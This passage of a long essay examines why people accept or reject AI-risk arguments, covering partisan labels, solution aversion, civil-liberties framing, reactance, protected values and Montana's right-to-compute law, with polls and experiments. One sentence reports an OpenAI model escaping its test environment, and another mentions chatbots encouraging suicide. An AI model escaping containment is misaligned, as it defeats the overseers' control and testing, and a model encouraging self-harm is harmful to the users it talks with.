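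Nicholas Grossman made a similar case in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026), published in the magazine Liberal Currents. He accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but thinks that obsessing over it leads people to neglect present harms. His examples include the US military's reliance on AI targeting in Iran, which he blames for the bombing of a school that killed over 100 children, and chatbots that have encouraged people to commit suicide. He writes that proven ways to deal with disruptive technology already exist, and that "apocalyptic fantasies can be a useful distraction" for people who oppose using them.

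Grossman therefore rejects a strong AI risk argument but supports regulation. His reasons mostly concern priorities, and people can disagree with those without suspecting a motive. He also makes the factual claim that many of AI's harms arise because people overrate what it can do. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment is evidence that AI can also be dangerous because it is capable.

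The essay also describes the people who believe in AI risk. Grossman says that a small group dominates the industry's thinking about safety with a "certainty and devotion resembling religion", and that part of its culture looks like a sex cult. If this is true, it may be a good reason not to let that group write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control. A reader who concluded that only strange people worry about catastrophe would have learned to treat the belief as a sign of group membership, which is how the process Kahan describes begins.

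There is little sign of this among Democrats in general, most of whom agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement about the risk of losing control of AI. The charge of hype seems to be associated more with a group of scholars and writers than with a party.

### Labels among technologists

People who work in technology name the two sides most explicitly. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and the word is usually an insult. An "accelerationist" wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Many accelerationists chose their label, and from 2022 some added "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, to their names on social media. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sharpened the division in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which describes a long campaign of demoralization against technology. He lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the campaign's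 names, so a reader who accepts his list will reject both an argument about extinction and a policy on abusive posts as part of that campaign.

Kahan's account seems more plausible among technologists than among voters, because technologists often depend on the same small circle for jobs, investment and friends, and can put these at risk by holding a view the circle rejects. But people also choose their circles. An engineer who already thinks the danger is small is more likely to join a company full of accelerationists, so we can't infer from her agreement with her colleagues whether they influenced her.

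Supporters of AI safety regulation whose careers and friendships depend on believing in AI risk have as much reason as accelerationists to find fault with unwelcome evidence. No experiment has compared how the two groups read the same evidence about AI, so there is no basis for assuming either is fairer.

Some people have refused both labels. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for "defensive", among other things. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people and be more careful with those that could destroy them. Such a position is harder to dismiss as the view of one side, although people have since started putting "d/acc" in their profiles as a label too.

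### People who break the pattern

Several prominent politicians and activists hold the view that their side is supposed to reject. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator, has proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, as did Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. On the left, Sanders and Casar want a law banning superintelligence.

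If rejecting AI risk were a sign of belonging to the right, Bannon should have faced a severe backlash for signing, and so should Sanders if it were a sign of belonging to the left. These cases suggest that neither party requires its members to hold a particular belief about superintelligence. They are not conclusive, because leaders help decide their group's view and so can sometimes depart from it.

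The theory might still apply to groups smaller than parties. Populist conservatives distrust large technology companies, while the investors allied with Trump want those companies to grow, and each group may have its own belief about AI that signals loyalty. But this version of the theory is too easy to defend, because one can nearly always find some group that shares a person's opinion. To test it, researchers would have to name the groups in advance and check whether members judge the same evidence differently once they learn what their group believes.

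Opinion about AI has also changed too quickly to be a settled sign of group membership. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reported a survey of 400 Americans in which socially conservative people were less comfortable than others with relying on AI to diagnose diseases or drive cars, and saw more risk in both. Castelo and Ward attributed this to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threats. Five years later, Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. The two results are not directly comparable, because the early survey measured social conservatism rather than party and asked about specific uses. Still, a fixed difference in temperament cannot easily explain why the parties' relative levels of worry have reversed since 2023.

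### Two experiments with chatbots

Two recent experiments varied partisan labels in conversations with chatbots. Both show how knowing a conversation partner's politics affects the conversation, though neither was designed to study opinions on AI regulation.

DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example, that rent control works well. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest version of the warning also included a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

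Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it still fell by 0.86 points, so the chatbot was 28 percent less persuasive. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Participants who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as a sign of motivated reasoning. But people who have just learned that their source is biased have good reason to question it.

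In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues wanted to know what happens when someone's opinion is not the one people expect from their party.

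Kim and colleagues measured polarization partly as the difference in warmth that participants felt towards the two parties. Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them, talking to a member of the other party who agreed reduced this difference by about 11 percent, mainly because participants felt warmer towards the other party. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed reduced it by about 7 percent, mainly because they felt colder towards their own. Neither conversation noticeably changed participants' opinions on the issue, and the effects on warmth had disappeared by a follow-up at least a month later. Hearing Bannon and Sanders agree about superintelligence might therefore make some people briefly less hostile to the other side, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to change their views on regulation.

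Wang (2026) registered a trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, that may test this more directly. It would ask 600 to 800 people to think about their economic group, their cultural group or neither, then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organizations. The registry entry, last updated on 6 September 2026, lists the trial as "in development" and gives no results. The trial may be too small to detect effects of the size Stagnaro and colleagues found. Its policy questions also cover inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, so it may show how identity affects opinions about AI in general without testing whether people oppose safety rules to protect their standing in a group.

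## Rejecting a risk because of its remedy

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike what others propose to do about it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University called this solution aversion. It is a form of motivated reasoning, but it does not require a cue from a political party or disapproving friends. Someone who hates the idea of a federal office licensing AI models could convince herself that the models are harmless without knowing what anyone else believes.

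### The climate and crime experiments

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, wanted to explain why Republicans are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats. They suspected that many Republicans object less to the science than to the usual remedy, which is more government regulation. One of their four studies was correlational. The other three were experiments with 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014).

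In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy for dealing with the rise. The policy was either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 55 percent of those who saw the free-market remedy thought temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the regulatory one. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

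Campbell and Kay found the same tendency among liberals when they disliked the remedy. In an experiment on violent home break-ins, the proposed remedy was either looser or tighter gun laws. Participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the remedy was looser laws. The remaining experiment, on air pollution that damages the lungs, again concerned Republicans' doubts about environmental science.

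Taber and Lodge's students read arguments for opposite conclusions, whereas Campbell and Kay gave all their participants the same prediction and randomly assigned the remedy that came with it. Republicans' existing beliefs about the climate therefore cannot explain the 33-point gap.

But the size of that gap is very uncertain. Even if the climate experiment had 188 participants and half were Republicans, only about 47 Republicans would have seen each remedy, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 50 points. Anyone who expected a rise of less than 3.2 degrees also counted as disagreeing, so the other 78 percent did not necessarily deny that the planet is warming. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

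Other researchers do not seem to have directly replicated the original experiments with more people. The closest study is *Not My Pandemic*, an experiment about COVID-19 with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the text they read emphasized government regulations. Liberals were less willing to support emergency authorization of vaccines when the text emphasized market-oriented solutions. The result for conservatives supports Campbell and Kay, but the result for liberals is about a policy, which people can turn against without changing their minds about the disease.

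Other evidence is correlational. Heterodox Academy, which promotes open debate in universities, describes a study of why liberals and conservatives disagreed about the threat from COVID-19. The political outcomes people wanted accounted for the disagreement better than their own experience of the pandemic did. That fits solution aversion, but people's views of the danger would also have affected which policies they wanted.

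Research on climate opinion has the same difficulty. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, especially among Republicans. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledged that opposition to the policies might be reducing belief, as Campbell and Kay proposed, rather than weaker belief causing opposition. They also found that most Republicans in national surveys in 2014 and 2016 did believe in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats. Solution aversion is therefore at most part of the reason that Republicans oppose climate policy.

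### Why the remedy should not change the estimate

A small calculation shows what is wrong with solution aversion. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000, in the same units as the cost of preventing it. A proposed rule would halve the chance. Its value is the reduction in the chance multiplied by the loss:

*(0.10 − 0.05) × 1,000 = 50*

One should support the rule if it costs 40 and oppose it if it costs 60, where the cost can include lost freedom as well as money. But the chance of catastrophe without the rule is 10 percent in both cases, because the cost of a remedy does not affect how dangerous AI is.

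Someone who opposes the rule at a cost of 60 has made no mistake so far. Solution aversion begins if her dislike of the rule leads her to lower her estimate of the danger to, say, 2 percent. The lower estimate doesn't change her decision about that rule, which she would have rejected anyway, but it could lead her to reject a cheaper rule that she would otherwise have accepted.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Value of halving it | Cost of the rule | Decision |
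|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 40 | Support |
| 10% | 50 | 60 | Oppose |
| 2% | 10 | 60 | Oppose |
| 10% | 50 | 20 | Support |
| 2% | 10 | 20 | Oppose |

The new rule costs 20, which is well worth it for anyone who still thinks the chance is 10 percent. She rejects it because she is still using the estimate she lowered so that she could reject the expensive rule.

Supporters of regulation can make the opposite mistake. A person who has long wanted to regulate technology companies may find an AI risk argument attractive because it gives her another reason to do so. If she raises her estimate of the risk from 10 to 15 percent, the rule that costs 60 appears to be worth 75 instead of 50. Campbell and Kay did not test for this error, but nothing in the logic makes it less likely than the one they studied.

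### What a remedy can reveal about experts

A remedy can reasonably affect what someone believes about a risk in one way, by giving them grounds to doubt the people warning of it. Most people cannot check a forecast about the climate or superintelligence, so they have to decide how far to trust whoever made it. If the experts seem to want the remedy for other reasons, they might have issued the warning even if the danger were small.

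Suppose Dana thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, and then hears an expert warn of one. She assumes that an impartial expert would have an 80 percent chance of giving this warning if the danger is real and a 20 percent chance if it is not. For an expert who wants the remedy anyway, she puts the chances at 80 and 70 percent. If she thinks one expert in four is biased in this way, the warning should raise her estimate to 38 percent. She then learns that the expert is recommending something his political allies have always wanted, and decides there is a 50 percent chance that he is biased. Her estimate should now be 31 percent.

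Dana trusts the expert less because of his remedy, and she has reasoned correctly. But she can only discount the warning. Even if she were certain that he was biased, her estimate would end at 22 percent, slightly above where it began. The expert's agenda therefore cannot justify thinking AI is safer after hearing the warning than before.

Some of Campbell and Kay's Republicans may have reasoned like Dana, taking the mention of a carbon tax as a sign that the prediction came from people with left-wing aims. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues tested how a remedy affects trust in the scientist who proposes it. They showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by a fictional Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He only described the dangers in one version, also recommended a mild measure in another, such as signs about hand washing,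 and recommended a controversial measure in a third, such as compulsory annual flu shots.

Recommending compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. The controversial remedy raised his credibility by 0.26 points in the article about severe weather and had no clear effect for marijuana or climate change. The mild remedy raised it for both severe weather and climate change. People evidently do not distrust every scientist who recommends a contentious policy. But these are averages across all participants, so a loss of trust among Republicans could have cancelled out a gain among Democrats.

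If the expert wanted the remedy before he had heard of the danger, Dana has a reason to doubt him. If he came to want it because of the danger, that isn't evidence about his honesty, since anyone who sincerely expected a catastrophe would recommend something drastic. The remedy should also matter less when Dana can examine the evidence directly, or when people who would normally hate the remedy give the same warning. Beall and colleagues say it is well established that people gain trust when they seem to argue against their own interests.

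By these standards, the remedy is a poor reason to dismiss warnings about AI as a whole. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. All three run companies that sell AI, and none obviously favors state control of industry. They might hope that a slowdown would protect them from smaller competitors, so their warnings are not disinterested either. But Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have both backed a ban on superintelligence, which a shared wish for bigger government cannot explain. The remedy is a better reason to doubt a particular advocate who has recommended the same controls for every technology.

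### The world government argument

Another argument against AI risk is that preventing a catastrophe would require a world government, so the danger cannot be serious. People rarely say this outright, but they may move from "the only way to stop this is a global dictatorship" to "this is science fiction" without giving any reason in between.

The conclusion does not follow, because a serious danger can be real even if its only remedy is terrible. A patient who learns that treating an infection would mean losing his leg has a strong reason to get a second opinion, but no reason to conclude that he is well. The argument would work only if people always had at least one option that wasn't terrible, and there is no reason to believe that.

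Denying a risk because one dislikes the remedy is easy to confuse with a valid argument, which accepts the risk and rejects the remedy. Suppose a world government would eliminate a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would be a loss of 1,000, reducing the expected loss by 100. If it also carried a 20 percent chance of permanent tyranny, a loss of 800, it would add an expected loss of 160, and one should oppose it. A person can reason this way and be more afraid of AI than most supporters of regulation are.

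Supporters can dispute the valid argument's premises by saying that tyranny is less likely than the critic thinks, or that prevention does not require a world government. Plan A, for instance, rests on an agreement between the United States and China. A critic who accepts the risk should be glad if the supporters are right, and should be looking for less harmful remedies herself. If she shows no interest in any remedy, even a voluntary one, she probably does not believe in the danger, and it is reasonable to ask whether she doubted it before she heard about world government.

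Some opponents say there is no point in worrying because a worldwide agreement is impossible. That would be a reason to expect little from one remedy, and perhaps not to pursue it at all, but it would not make the danger any smaller.

### The Politico poll

Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a poll that Politico published on 16 September 2026. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent thought the risk significant and 26 percent thought it moderate, for a total of 63 percent. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

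| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development to reduce the risks | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Keep building more advanced AI for its benefits | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Politico also found that respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" other countries to reduce the risk, as quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Many people, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping a lead over countries such as China.

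Solution aversion means doubting a risk because one dislikes the remedy. Someone who believes AI is dangerous but still opposes slowing it down does not fit that description. She may put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and reject a rule because she thinks its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. One drawback is losing the lead in AI to China, and people disagree about how much that matters. In a June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. Two voters who are equally afraid of AI could therefore disagree about whether to slow it down. The one who opposes a pause may be wrong about China, or about how much a pause would help, but then the disagreement is about the remedy.

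Sixty percent of Trump voters saw a moderate or greater risk, even though Trump called such fears a "hoax" on the second day of the poll. If solution aversion were a powerful force on this issue, we might expect most of them to deny the danger, since they are less willing to pay to reduce it. Only 44 percent wanted a pause, so at least 16 percent saw the risk without supporting one. The same subtraction gives at least 12 percent of Harris voters. Some of these people may have been undecided, so we cannot tell from the published totals how many accepted the danger and actively chose to keep building.

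The poll also cannot rule out solution aversion among the 22 percent who saw little or no risk. Some of them may have dismissed the risk because they disliked pauses and regulators. Others may have found the evidence weak or distrusted its source, as Ben did. Of all respondents, 26 percent thought that AI leaders issue these warnings as marketing, while about half thought the leaders believed them. A pollster would have to vary the proposed remedy to separate these groups.

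### Testing solution aversion on AI

No published study appears to have done this for AI. Surveys have found that people who consider AI risky are more likely to want regulation, but either view could cause the other, as with climate change. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some critics of chip controls choose not to believe in superintelligence, which would be an example of solution aversion, but he too offers only a correlation.

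The experiment would be simple to run. Participants would all read the same AI risk argument, followed by a randomly chosen remedy, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. For Republicans, the remedies might be safety standards that companies write themselves and an international agency with power over American firms. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI rules, so the agency should be unwelcome to many of them. Democrats would need a different unwelcome remedy, such as giving a few large companies exclusive control of the most powerful models.

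Two more groups would make the results much easier to interpret: one that reads the argument with no remedy, and one that reads neither. People who see an unwelcome remedy may give a lower estimate than those who read the argument alone only because they discount the expert, as Dana did. If their estimate is lower than that of people who read neither, distrust of the expert cannot explain it, and solution aversion becomes the likely cause. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take nearly 400 people from each party in every group. In the climate experiment, at most about an eighth as many Republicans saw each remedy.

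## How a civil-liberties frame changes judgment of a policy

Solution aversion changes how dangerous a person thinks AI is. But she can also turn against a rule without changing that estimate or learning anything new about the rule. A reminder that freedom is at stake may be enough. Political scientists call a presentation that makes one consideration more prominent an emphasis frame. For example, "chip inspections would let officials into private data centres" and "chip inspections would show who is building dangerous systems" can both be true of the same rule, but the first emphasises government intrusion and the second emphasises safety.

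### Attitudes as weighted sums

The standard model of framing treats an attitude as a sum:

*attitude = (weight of safety × score on safety) + (weight of liberty × score on liberty) + …*

A score is how well a person thinks a policy does on one consideration, and a weight is how much that consideration matters to her. The weights add up to 1. For example, she might score a rule on licensing AI developers at +3 for safety and -4 for liberty.

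| | Safety | Liberty | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prominent | 0.6 × 3 | 0.4 × -4 | +0.2 |
| Liberty prominent | 0.4 × 3 | 0.6 × -4 | -1.2 |
| Liberty prominent, narrower rule | 0.4 × 3 | 0.6 × -1 | +0.6 |

Between the first row and the second, she goes from mild support to clear opposition, although her beliefs about the rule haven't changed. In the third row, she has learned that the rule covers only a few of the largest companies, so her liberty score rises from -4 to -1. This ordinary persuasion restores her support, even though liberty is still foremost in her mind.

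Frames should have the most influence on people with mixed feelings. This woman is neutral when safety has a weight of about 0.57, so a small shift from that weight would lead her to support or oppose the rule. Someone who scored the rule at +3 and +1 would support it whatever the weights.

A civil-liberties frame can change how much weight a person gives to liberty and safety even if she has no motive to reach a particular conclusion, and the change need not be a mistake. The frame improves her judgment if it reminds her of liberty concerns she had forgotten, but worsens it if it makes her forget about safety. The model provides no standard for deciding which weights are correct.

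### News about a Klan rally

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports the best-known experiments on this kind of frame. In the first, participants watched one of two local television stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. A second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service, had the same result.

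Nelson and colleagues also found that the stories changed how important people thought public order was, as the weighting model predicts. They found no sign of another possible explanation, that a story about free speech simply brought free speech to mind more quickly.

The stories may also have changed beliefs. A report about disruption can lead viewers to expect violence, which would make them rate the rally worse on public order as well as give public order more weight. Similarly, a person who hears that chip controls are "Orwellian" may give more weight to privacy, or she may come to believe that the government would monitor her laptop. Correcting that belief should help if it is false, but she has no false belief to correct if she has only given privacy more weight.

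In politics people usually hear from both sides, but the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued in 2004 that most framing experiments had presented only one. They ran survey experiments that included both. One asked whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. When the question began "Given the importance of free speech", 85 percent said yes, compared with 45 percent when it began "Given the risk of violence". Other respondents, who heard both phrases, tended to take the side that fitted the values they already held. The same happened with a question about government spending on the poor, where one frame was about helping people get ahead and the other was about higher taxes.

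Sniderman and Theriault concluded that an open debate helps people work out which position follows from their own principles. But Chong and Druckman later found that a strong frame could influence opinion more than a weak one, even when people encountered the weak one more often. Someone who gets all her news about AI from one side may also never hear a competing frame.

### Seeing a violation

The weighting model assumes that people know what a policy does and disagree about what matters. People who care equally about a liberty can also disagree about whether anyone has violated it. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people's sympathies affect what they see.

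The study concerned the distinction American law makes between speech and conduct. The government may restrict what protesters do if its reason is unrelated to their message. For example, Kahan and his co-authors explain that it may punish people for burning draft cards, which are proof of complying with the draft, but not for burning the flag, because the usual reason for punishing that is dislike of what it expresses. Police may likewise break up a protest that blocks a doorway but not one that merely offends people. To apply this rule, a juror has to decide whether the protesters were blocking the doorway.

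In a study by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, about 200 Americans acted as jurors in a case brought by protesters whose demonstration the police had broken up. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked them from entering a building. The protesters said they had only argued their case passionately. All the participants watched essentially the same video. Half were told it showed abortion opponents outside a clinic, and the other half were told it showed students outside a military recruitment centre, protesting against the policy that then kept openly gay people out of the armed forces.

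The footage came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where members of the Westboro Baptist Church, known for its anti-gay pickets, demonstrated in 2009 and attracted large crowds of counter-demonstrators. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that a trial run with judges and lawyers confirmed that viewers would believe either story.

A questionnaire sorted participants by whether they favoured traditional hierarchies or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. The table gives the share of each group who said the protesters were blocking pedestrians.

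| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, community first | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical, individual first | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian, community first | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian, individual first | 76% | 45% |

Both hierarchical groups saw more blocking when the cause was gay rights, and both egalitarian groups saw more when the cause was opposition to abortion. If the four groups were about the same size, the overall figures were 58 percent for the clinic and 59 percent for the recruitment centre, so anyone looking only at the totals would have thought the cause made no difference. According to the study, as quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, some people saw "earnest voicing of dissent" where others saw physical intimidation.

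Kahan and his co-authors call this danger "cognitive illiberalism". A juror may sincerely want to protect everyone's speech equally and still protect mainly the speech she likes, because she sees threats and obstruction in the rest.

The individual figures are rough. Two hundred people divided evenly among eight cells makes 25 in each, so the 35-point difference in the first row could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 points. Some participants may also have been like Ben, who judged a report by what he already knew about AI labs. Anyone who had read about protesters blockading abortion clinics had some reason to think unclear footage showed a blockade. "Blocking" is also vague, so two people may agree that a pedestrian had to walk round a protester but disagree about whether that counts as blocking.

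More recent work found a similar pattern, but less consistently across political groups. In preregistered experiments, Reimer (2025) asked people how acceptable they found protest actions such as blocking a road, rather than what they saw protesters do. Progressives found the same actions more acceptable when they shared the protesters' cause. Conservatives did so to some extent on abortion, but they disapproved equally of protests for and against defunding the police.

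The claim that an AI rule violates a liberty usually includes a factual claim about what the rule lets officials do. Suppose half the participants in an experiment read that data-centre inspections would catch Chinese spies, and half read that the same inspections would prevent superintelligence. If the first group expected inspectors to see less of customers' private data than the second group did, the likely reason would be sympathy for the inspections' purpose. The protest study gives as much reason to expect supporters of a rule to overlook a real intrusion as to expect opponents to imagine one.

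Legal training may help people interpret laws without bias. In a later study, Kahan and other colleagues gave 253 judges and 800 members of the public statutes to interpret. The public's answers followed their cultural values, but the judges' answers did not, even though the judges were divided along the same lines on issues such as climate change. Practising lawyers did about as well as the judges, while law students did little better than the public. So a lawyer's reading of an AI bill probably deserves more trust than a layperson's on social media. But the lawyers in the study were not representing clients, as many lawyers who comment on AI bills are.

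### Resistance to being told

Reactance is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in the 1960s that when people feel someone is taking away a choice, they become motivated to restore it and find it more attractive. In the weighting model, reactance would increase the weight people give to liberty. It is a motive in Kunda's sense, but it isn't necessarily tied to political party.

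In an experiment, Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits. Those who read that the change was certain to happen viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, and cared less about the freedom they would lose. Those who read that it might still not happen viewed it less favourably than the comparison group and cared more about that freedom. The results suggest that people resist a restriction while they can hope to stop it, and accept it once they can't.

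Most AI safety rules are still proposals, so by this account reactance to them should be at its strongest now, and some of the opposition might fade if the rules became law. This is a guess based on an experiment about driving. People may also object more to a proposal because objecting can still change the outcome.

Attempts to persuade can provoke reactance too. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine a campaign contacting them about a political issue they cared about. The campaign wanted either to inform them or to change their minds, and used either a human or a chatbot. In both countries, people found openly persuasive contact less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and trusted the organization behind it less. Using a chatbot had similar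 effects.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider reactance a plausible explanation for the dislike of persuasion, but people may also dislike it because they expect campaigners who want to change their minds to leave out inconvenient facts. The experiment did not test whether anyone became more hostile to the campaign's cause. If persuasion does have this effect, groups that campaign for or against AI safety rules could create some of the resistance they meet.

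### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people will not trade any liberty for safety. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected value" for a value that someone refuses to trade for anything else, however large the benefit. In the weighting model, a protected value has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0. If liberty were a protected value for the woman, her attitude to the licensing rule would be -4. It would remain -4 even if the rule became ten times as good at preventing a catastrophe, and would improve only if the rule restricted liberty less.

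People who hold such values can object even to thinking about a trade. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), participants judged a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then chose to save the boy. When he instead had to choose which of two boys would get a transplant, they thought better of him for taking a long time. The participants evidently believed that a decent person would not need to weigh a life against money.

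People may refuse to answer an economist who asks how much privacy they would give up to make a catastrophe 1 percent less likely. Their refusal does not show that they have misunderstood the rule or that their party has told them what to think. But protected values, which people say they would never trade away, are often less absolute than they sound. When Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of cases in which the benefits would be great enough to justify a trade, many stopped insisting that no trade was ever acceptable.

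A supporter of AI safety regulation can also have a protected value. If she says no benefit could justify any risk of human extinction, then no evidence about lost freedom or slower medical research will make her accept faster AI development. She and a critic who rejects any inspection of private computers may both fully understand a proposal and still be unable to negotiate a compromise.

### The right to compute

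Some American states have begun to write a liberty frame into law, starting with Montana. Its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, says that restricting people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes infringes their fundamental rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines computational resources broadly, to include hardware, software, networks and machine learning.

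The wording comes from strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws burdening fundamental rights. In an ordinary dispute over regulation, the challenger has to show that the government acted unreasonably. Under strict scrutiny, the government has to prove that it needed the restriction and that no milder one would have worked. This is similar to giving liberty a high weight before hearing the arguments for and against a policy.

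The Act does not treat computing as a protected value, however, because it lists interests that can justify a restriction:

- making sure that operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI have a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
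- preventing or stopping nuisances caused by data centres

The best-known law against restricting AI also contains a small AI safety rule, which requires the operators in the first item to write such a policy.

The list does not include misuse of AI to build weapons or the loss of human control, but it is not exhaustive, and a state could easily argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. Showing that a rule was necessary and narrow would be harder. A requirement to test the few most powerful models would have a better chance than a licence for everyone who trains a model, and good evidence of the danger would help. Under the Act, the government can therefore defend a rule by arguing that AI is dangerous, but it has to prove that argument in court.

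Montana's right-to-compute law has limited practical reach. It constrains state and local governments, but it cannot stop Congress from passing a federal rule, and a later legislature could repeal it. None of the leading AI companies is based in the state. The law's main influence may be as a model for other states. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for mostly conservative state legislators, has adopted a version, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution.

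### Liberty against safety in an experiment on AI

No published experiment seems to have compared a liberty frame with a safety frame for an AI rule. The Program for Public Consultation's survey on government tests came fairly close, but all respondents saw the arguments from both sides, so it cannot show how either set alone would have affected their views. The opposing side's main concern was also innovation, not liberty.

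A proper test could copy Sniderman and Theriault's design. Researchers would first ask participants how much they value privacy, property and security. Everyone would then read the same description of a rule, such as registration and inspection of large data centres. One group would also read that the rule protects the public from a catastrophe, and a second that it gives the government power over private computing. A third group would read both statements, and a fourth would read neither. Researchers would then ask participants what the rule requires and whether they support it. If the second group opposed the rule more but described it just as accurately, the frame would have changed how much weight they gave to each value. If they had come to think that the rule covered home computers, the frame would have changed their beliefs about the rule.

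Such an experiment would still not show whether critics use the word "liberty" instead of examining a rule, because that depends on how they respond when the rule's provisions change.

### Where civil-liberties organisations stand

Concern for liberty can count in favour of regulating AI, and civil-liberties organisations do not oppose most of the rules. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from Trump's bill in 2025. In 2020 it sued Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, under an Illinois law that requires consent for the use of biometric data. The settlement barred Clearview from selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. In cases like this, regulation protects liberty because the threat to privacy comes from the company.

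These organisations are more wary of rules about publishing software or AI-generated speech. In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software without a government licence. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing. Opponents of restrictions on open-weight models can make a similar argument, though trained parameters express a person's ideas much less obviously than code written for people to read. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla organised a letter urging the Commerce Department to protect openness in AI. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues that the First Amendment covers speech people make with AI, and has opposed state laws against political deepfakes.

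The ACLU's record fits neither the view that regulation is tyranny nor the view that people who raise civil liberties are making excuses for industry. Most of that record concerns surveillance, discrimination and speech, but rules meant to prevent catastrophe raise some of the same issues, especially when they involve inspecting data centres or stopping people from publishing a model. A group that wants strict limits on facial recognition could reasonably oppose both the inspections and the publication bans.

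## The charge of a "surveillance state" against AI chip controls

Readers can tell whether a critic who calls a rule "Orwellian" has examined it only by comparing the charge with the rule's provisions. Chip controls suit this comparison because the AI Futures Project has described Plan A in great detail and people on both sides have written about it at length.

### A test for substitution

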